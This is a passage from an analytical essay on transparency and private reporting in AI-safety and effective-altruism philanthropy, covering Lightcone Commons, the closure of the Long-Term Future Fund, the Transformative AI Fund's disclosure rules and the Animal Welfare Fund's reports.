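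An evaluator may want anonymity for reasons that have little to do with any one grant. Friends and colleagues may start pitching projects to people who control large sums, or stop speaking frankly to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of the named evaluators, worried about this when he agreed to evaluate for Lightcone Commons too. He added in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that it hadn't happened to him in four rounds with SFF, which made him less worried.

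### Public reasons from individual evaluators

SFF allows evaluators to publish their own estimates, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and anonymous colleagues' identities. If both named members of the Freedom Track published theirs, readers might be able to estimate the third member's recommendations by subtracting the published ones from the track's totals. SFF accepts this risk and asks people not to attempt the calculation.

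Mowshowitz has used some of this freedom. He described his first round in public in 2021 and published long guides to non-profits in 2024 and 2025, each written after he had evaluated applications for SFF. Small donors could use the guides without joining a funding round. In July 2026 he planned a third guide, but on 1 December he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he hadn't had time to renew the guide, and he offered a shorter update on his top choices instead.

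Voluntary explanations were rare at the LTFF too. An evaluator's private notes affect where millions of dollars go, while a public guide takes extra work to write and is for readers who may each give a few hundred dollars.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, extends the private model to many more funders. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. New funders first have a call with Habryka, who wants to be sure that they will treat applicants' information as sensitive and that they may well give $50,000 or more in the coming round. They can then read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money.

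Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative list of funders included Tallinn, the LTFF, with about $2 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving has long distributed. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them, roughly a fifth of the total. Evaluators can also use pseudonyms, though Habryka expects funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators with less money because their other work is harder to look up.

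Applicants cannot hide from these readers in the same way. Any funder, evaluator or "direct grantor" (someone with a budget to make quick grants on their own) may show an application to outside references, and Lightcone Commons warns that these people may also reveal publicly that someone has applied. It tells applicants to leave out very sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them directly. At Lightspeed, applicants could put such information in a confidential field, but every funder could read it. Keeping it off the platform protects applicants better now that there are more funders, some of whom they can't identify.

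Successful applicants also have little control over publicity afterwards. Funders can publish the grants they make, and evaluators can publish their funding order, with each project's name and how much of the recommended amount it received. A full order could therefore show which projects an evaluator wanted to support but no one funded. The LTFF gave both grantees and rejected applicants more privacy.

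The platform also imported recent applications to the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This changed little for Manifund applicants, whose proposals were already public. LTFF applicants were used to a small group of managers reading their plans, and now more funders could read those plans. Lightcone emailed applicants instructions for editing the imported versions. Habryka doesn't say in his post whether applicants had agreed to the transfer first, though some may have done so when they applied.

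By 14 November 2026, the first round's grants had been decided, and Lightcone Commons was inviting visitors to its website to read a report on what it had funded. The public had not been able to follow the round while the decisions were being made.

### Paying evaluators to explain themselves

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can earn money by explaining their decisions, unlike the LTFF managers of 2019, who were unpaid. The platform charges funders 2% of each grant to pay the evaluator who recommended it, and another 3% for itself. Explanations are optional, but funders are more likely to trust an evaluator whose reasoning they can read.

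An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. Habryka expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each round. If the first round takes 60 to 80 hours in total, the pay is about $250 to $330 an hour, which is good for part-time work at a charity. Some of that pay covers writing that the LTFF's managers never had time to do.

But evaluators earn the fee by persuading funders to follow them, whether or not the grants turn out well. A confident account of why a project will succeed may attract more money than a careful list of doubts, at least until funders have seen several rounds of results. Funders can guard against this by reading the evaluators' debates, which the platform encourages and sometimes records. Habryka provides no way to veto other people's grants, so an evaluator who disagrees with one has to convince the funders.

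Outsiders can't read the evaluations, so it is hard for them to tell whether evaluators are more candid in private. The platform's settings at least make candor easier, because evaluators can keep a document to themselves, share it with selected people, or show it to everyone on the platform except applicants. A researcher who doubts a colleague's plan can explain why without the colleague reading the explanation, which was much harder in a public LTFF writeup.

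Habryka runs the platform, evaluates applications and chooses most of the other evaluators. His staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. One commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money according to the staff's preferences. Lightcone Infrastructure also depends on grants, and SFF recommended $1,311,000 for it in 2025. Funders have some protection because they can bring in their own evaluators and ignore the ratings. Outsiders can't see the ratings, so they can't tell how much influence the ratings have.

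### Longview's two kinds of report

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs several funds, publishes an annual report on its Emerging Challenges Fund but reports privately on another fund. The Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund is private. It supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, for work that included research, communications and advocacy on the regulation of advanced AI. The *Frontier AI Fund* page offers the fund's first report to potential donors who want to give more than $100,000, which is about 145 times the average contribution to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

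Longview doesn't explain the difference on that page. It may be protecting grantees who work on contested policy, which was one of Karnofsky's reasons for publishing less in 2016. It may also find it easier to raise large donations in private conversations, with the report as part of the pitch. Protecting grantees could justify keeping strategies and doubts confidential, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a whole report from people who want to give $5,000.

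Longview offers the report to people before they donate, as Lightcone Commons does with its evaluations. The information is most useful then, because a donor who dislikes the grants can decide not to give. LTFF donors usually saw a payout report only after the fund had spent their donation.

### How much checking donors can do

Access to the reasoning helps only if donors have time to use it. Habryka recommends that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about 10 hours reading evaluations and listening to debates. Those who want to choose projects themselves should expect to spend about 50 hours. Funders who bring their own evaluator may need only two or three hours.

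If a donor's time is worth $200 an hour, 10 hours of reading costs $2,000. That is 2% of a $100,000 gift, a reasonable price for avoiding a bad decision, but nearly three times a $690 donation. Most small donors would therefore never read a fund's evaluations, even if the fund shared them with everyone instead of only with large donors.

Even if only a few donors study a public writeup closely, they can tell the others what they found, as commenters on the LTFF's 2019 writeups did. One public writeup can therefore serve thousands of donors, whereas a private evaluation helps only the funders who read it and has to persuade each of them.

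Even insiders can't check everything. SFF's evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the 2026 round, which had more than 200 applications. That is less than nine minutes per application, before counting any meetings. Mowshowitz spent more time than this, several times more in some rounds, and still thought the process was breaking down. He expects Lightcone Commons to work better because evaluators can ignore applications outside their areas. But some applications may then get little attention from anyone, and only people on the platform can find out which ones.

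### When applicants can't answer

Private criticism can hurt applicants more than a published writeup because they can't correct it. The EA Hotel's founder was able to correct Habryka's published writeup in 2019. Applicants don't see the evaluations on Lightcone Commons, so an evaluator who mixes up two people or misunderstands a budget may never find out. Mowshowitz noticed in his first SFF round that even a vague remark about an applicant's competence could badly damage its chances.

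The readers of these evaluations are also the people most likely to fund the applicant next. A graduate student whose application fails at one fund can normally try another, where nobody has read the first fund's notes. When funders share a platform, one evaluator's mistake can reach all of them in the same week. The S-process limits this risk because one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money can get a project funded even if the others object. A single good evaluation can also help a little-known applicant with many funders at once.

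Funders could give applicants some protection without publishing anything. According to a commenter who appears to help run SFF, the fund asks its evaluators to give some feedback to the organisations they assess. Lightcone Commons could go further by letting applicants read the factual part of an evaluation before the funders decide, while keeping the evaluator's opinion of their ability private. That would take more time, but the applicants would do most of the checking.

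Critics who aren't funders have even less information. They can count SFF's grants, look for connections to the evaluators it names and read whatever Lightcone Commons and its funders publish. The people who have seen the reasoning have promised to keep much of it confidential. The donor jury that a commenter proposed for the LTFF would also have kept the details secret, but it would have published its votes. A funder appalled by the evaluations on Lightcone Commons can withdraw their money without saying anything publicly, and someone who gave $50 to one of the participating funds would have no way of knowing.

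## 2024 to 2026: The Long-Term Future Fund closes and its successor promises quarterly reports

The LTFF's June 2024 report seems to have been its last. It covered grants up to 31 March 2024, and the fund stayed open for more than two years after that.

### Grants that no report covers

EA Funds counts more than 820 grants by the LTFF. The payout reports from 2019 to March 2024 cover about 630 of them, and the fund made few grants before 2019. That leaves roughly 180 grants, worth perhaps $8 million to $10 million, and the fund presumably made most of them after its last report. This is a rough estimate, partly because EA Funds may be counting grants that it recommended but never paid. If the estimate is about right, the LTFF gave away around a quarter of its money without reporting on it.

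Donors could look for these grants in the database. In April 2026, it listed no grants from that year for any of EA Funds' four funds. Visitors had to filter or download the list to see how recent the LTFF's entries were. Even a fully updated database would have left out the unreported grants. The LTFF had disclosed the number and, later, the value of these grants only in its payout reports. When the reports stopped, donors could no longer tell how much of the fund's money was going to recipients with no public entry.

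In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund announced a trial return to grant rounds, partly to give donors "clearer feedback on the impact of their contributions". It set a deadline of 15 February 2025, promised decisions by the end of March and hoped to pay out most of the money by the end of April. Rounds would also give the managers a natural time to resume writing reports.

A reader commenting on the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement (2024) quoted a notice on the application page that the fund couldn't currently make grants ending after 31 August 2025, so a researcher paid at the end of April could have had about four months of support. EA Funds was moving from Effective Ventures to CEA at the time, which probably explains the limit. The move also paused new grants across EA Funds in June and July 2025, according to EA Funds' *April to June 2025* (2025), a report on the Animal Welfare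 Fund. The LTFF doesn't appear to have published a report on what its early 2025 round funded.

### A record that belonged to particular people

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, announced its closure on 11 August 2026. He wrote for himself and noted that other managers might disagree with parts of his account. The managers wanted to spend their time on other things, and many more funders were making small AI safety grants than in 2017.

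He decided not to give the Long-Term Future Fund's name to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and new managers would have started with a reputation they hadn't earned. A new name would encourage donors to judge the new team on its own results.

This is considerate towards donors, but it also shows how little of the fund's judgement was written down. If the managers had published their reasons for most grants, along with the results, donors could have learned which kinds of reasoning worked and asked whether the new team reasoned the same way. After March 2024, donors had only the managers' reputations and the older writeups. Parikh is advising the new team, so it has more to draw on than the public does.

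Parikh also described a constraint on the fund that its list of grants could not have shown. Many of the grants that most excited him created legal risk for CEA, such as those to for-profit companies or for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Others threatened the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism. Over time he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what CEA could handle. He thought CEA was making a reasonable tradeoff, but not one he wanted to make himself.

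LTFF donors might have liked to know this earlier. Donors can't tell from a database of successful applications that a manager has stopped considering a certain kind of project, and a donor who gave to support unusual grants could have chosen a different fund. EA Funds could have warned donors in a sentence on the fund's page, without mentioning any applicant. Such grants remain within the new fund's scope, and Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were working on better ways to process them.

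### Dividing the last $3.7 million

The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining balance, or $2.8 million, to fund existing applications and other projects within the fund's scope. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the new Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) as a seed grant. Parikh's post describes this split twice. In one description, the whole balance goes to "[new fund]", apparently a placeholder from a draft, but the managers still decide how to spend most of it.

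The seed grant moved money that LTFF donors had given for long-term risks in general to TAIF, which supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. Parikh noted that the LTFF had mostly funded AI work in recent years, and he believed the plan was faithful to donors' preferences, though he didn't mention asking donors.

Most of the $2.8 million was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform. He was helping to decide where the LTFF's money went while also running the platform and evaluating its applicants. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone agreed to waive its usual fees, which would have been about $100,000 on the LTFF's $2 million.

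One reader welcomed the waiver but thought it didn't address the larger problem of bias in who receives the money. Because the field is so small, the reader expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the LTFF and Lightcone staff choosing them. The reader considered these conflicts of interest inevitable and acceptable "as long as its recognised".

The objection seems right. Without the fees, nobody at Lightcone earns more by sending the LTFF's money to one project over another, but a manager can still favour a friend's project without being paid to. The platform also gains from having another $2 million in its first round. Parikh had a good reason for the arrangement, since it let the people donors had trusted keep choosing the grants. But managers who recognise a conflict should state it beside the grant, as Habryka did in 2019 when the LTFF funded his housemate. Lightcone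 Commons makes nothing public by default, and Parikh didn't promise LTFF donors a separate account of how the managers spent the final $2.8 million.

Applicants got clearer terms on who would see their applications. The managers shared an application with Lightcone Commons only if the applicant had allowed other funders to see it, and Parikh promised to tell applicants directly if the managers passed their applications to TAIF.

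### The Transformative AI Fund's rules

EA Funds describes TAIF as "transparent by default". The fund lists public grants in the existing database and plans to publish regular reports, quarterly at first, on its website and the EA Forum. These will break down its grants by cause area and size, assess their impact, and include "representative write-ups" of what it funded and why. If the fund and a grantee agree that the work should stay private, the fund will leave the grant out of the database but include it in the reports' figures.

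| | EA Funds' policy from November 2021 | TAIF's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on privacy | The grantee | The fund, "in collaboration with the grantee" |
| Reason required | None | The work should not be public |
| Effect on the chance of funding | Perhaps slightly lower for established organisations, very rarely any effect for individuals | Not stated |
| Public entry for a private grant | Not specified; in practice, an anonymous entry or none | None |
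| Private grants in published totals | Not promised, though later reports gave them | Promised |
| Explanations of other grants | Not promised | Representative writeups in regular reports |

The biggest change is in who decides whether a grant is anonymised or left unreported. Zhang and colleagues attributed all such grants in the 2024 report to grantees' requests, whereas TAIF's wording suggests that the fund has to agree. That is closer to Evan Hubinger's May 2021 condition that applicants for anonymous grants have compelling reasons.

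TAIF's wording also refers to the work, not the person. Research on how to misuse biotechnology clearly qualifies. An engineer who doesn't want her employer to find out that she is leaving may not qualify, because her research isn't sensitive, and the same goes for someone who wants to keep quiet about needing money. Asya Bergal had these people in mind when she made reports optional. EA Funds may intend to treat them generously, but it doesn't explain what happens if the fund and a grantee disagree, which a cautious applicant needs to know before applying. If the fund reads its rule strictly, it will prevent the routine anonymity that bothered Linchuan Zhang in 2024, but it will probably also lose some applicants.

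TAIF doesn't mention anonymised entries, which 25 grantees had chosen in the LTFF's 2024 report. Under TAIF's rules as written, each of them would have had to appear by name or be left off the list, so donors would learn some grantees' names but no longer see what the omitted grants were for.

The promised breakdowns could make up for part of that loss, and might reveal more than EA Funds intends. If a quarterly report showed six grants for AI governance, totaling $410,000, and the database listed five from the same quarter, totaling $350,000, anyone could work out that the fund had made one private governance grant of $60,000. That is nearly as informative as an anonymised entry, and a grantee who agreed to have no entry may not expect this much to be public.

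This would happen often because each report would cover few grants. At the LTFF's average grant size, TAIF's seed money would pay for only about 21. The fund could avoid the problem by leaving private grants out of the breakdowns and giving their number and combined value on a separate line. Donors would then know how much money went to private grants, but not what kind of work it paid for.

EA Funds doesn't mention outside review of private grants, a limit on their share of the budget, or special conflict-of-interest rules for them. It also doesn't warn donors about private grants on the fund's page. The page, *Transformative AI Fund*, has a section on why someone might not donate, but the only reason it gives is doubt that AI will be transformative or dangerous. A commenter had complained about the same omission on the older funds' pages.

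### Reporting at the Animal Welfare Fund

EA Funds wants TAIF to follow the path of its Animal Welfare Fund. It credits that fund's recent success mainly to Karolina Sarek, who took over full-time and hired a team. EA Funds praised the fund's strategy and fundraising rather than its reporting, but the Animal Welfare Fund's reports still give the best idea of what TAIF's might look like.

The Animal Welfare Fund had also stopped reporting regularly to save its managers' time. One of its reports covered almost two years, from May 2022 to March 2024. In its next report, on April to October 2024, the fund said it had deliberately become more open and resumed detailed reports now that it had more support. It published quarterly reports in the first half of 2025 and gained two full-time managers in May of that year.

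It then combined the third and fourth quarters because the pause had left it with fewer grants to report. The combined report, *Animal Welfare Fund* (Sarek, Dullaghan and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 21 January 2026, three weeks after the period ended. The LTFF had taken more than seven months to report on the second half of 2021.

EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026), the version on the fund's website, reports 134 applications and 21 approved grants, worth $2,482,552. The fund had paid 11 of these, worth $944,428, and lists each with its amount and purpose. The report also names two that the fund had recommended to partners or funded with them. The other eight, worth roughly $1.2 million, are not listed. They appear to have been awaiting payment rather than kept private, so a later report should list them.

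One of the 11 paid grants is anonymous. The entry reads "Private grant for work on cage-free commitments" and gives the amount, $60,000, which is about 6% of the money paid. The fund doesn't explain why the grantee wanted privacy or report any outside review. But TAIF's rules would have kept the grant out of the database altogether, so TAIF has promised less disclosure of anonymous grants than the fund it is modeled on provides.

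Three grants, making up about 40% of the money the fund had paid, have writeups. The equivalent share in the LTFF's last report was about 7%. The new writeups explain the problem each grantee works on, what it plans to do and why the fund's money would make a difference. For example, a British group that campaigns for crabs and lobsters received $137,000, partly because it was the main organisation pressing for their legal protection and two-thirds of the companies it assessed had adopted welfare policies.

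All three writeups are favourable, and the managers state no doubts about the grantees, give no estimates of success and report no disagreements. The largest grant, $214,678, went to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation where one of the fund's senior managers used to work on farmed animals. The Animal Welfare Fund mentioned his old job when it introduced him to donors in 2025, but the writeup doesn't mention it or explain whether he took part in the decision. He may well have recused himself, as EA Funds' internal policy requires by default.

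Publishing on time also didn't prevent errors. The writeup about a farm company in Pakistan gives its grant as $47,000, while the list gives $27,000. The website lists a $105,750 grant to Conservation X Labs as "general support", but the Animal Welfare Fund's Forum version describes it as a stipend for a new position. Readers can catch these differences because the fund published each grant twice. It did so within a month of the period's end, when its managers could still easily check which version was right.

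The reports contain little about results. In 2024, the fund explained that its grants were too recent for the first reports on them to include outcome data. In a comment on the January 2026 report, a reader asked whether the fund planned to publish cost-effectiveness analyses of its past grants.

TAIF may find this kind of reporting harder. The Animal Welfare Fund recommended 54 grants worth $5.39 million in about a year, averaging roughly $100,000 each. In the eleven months of its last report, the LTFF paid out almost the same amount in 141 grants. It also received 825 applications, or 75 a month, compared with about 22 a month at the Animal Welfare Fund in late 2025. TAIF is taking on the same kind of small grants as the LTFF with one full-time head and, at its launch, a vacancy for a second grantmaker. It can manage a few writeups every quarter, but explaining every grant would take far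 more of its time than it would take the Animal Welfare Fund.

TAIF's grantees will also differ from the Animal Welfare Fund's, most of which are organisations that campaign in public and benefit from attention. TAIF expects to support many individuals, and individuals asked the LTFF for privacy much more often than one time in 11.

### Before the first report

EA Funds told readers to expect TAIF's first quarterly report before the end of 2026. As of 5 December, the report does not appear to have been published yet. EA Funds declined to promise response times at launch but said it would publish figures on them in a later report. It asked people to judge the fund by its reports rather than by the launch announcement.

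Giving What We Can, which had relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after evaluating it in 2023, is also waiting. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* lists TAIF as a supported programme but not a recommended one. Supported programmes have to work on a pressing problem and take a reasonably promising approach, judging by public information. Giving What We Can doesn't think its verdict on the LTFF applies to TAIF, which has new managers and a somewhat different remit.

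It does consider the seed grant a positive sign, since the LTFF's managers could have spent that money themselves. But the sign is weak, because Parikh is now an adviser to TAIF and the managers gave the money before the new team had made any grants. Giving What We Can plans its own evaluation once the fund has a track record, most likely in early 2027. By then TAIF may have published one or two reports, and most of the projects in them will have barely started.
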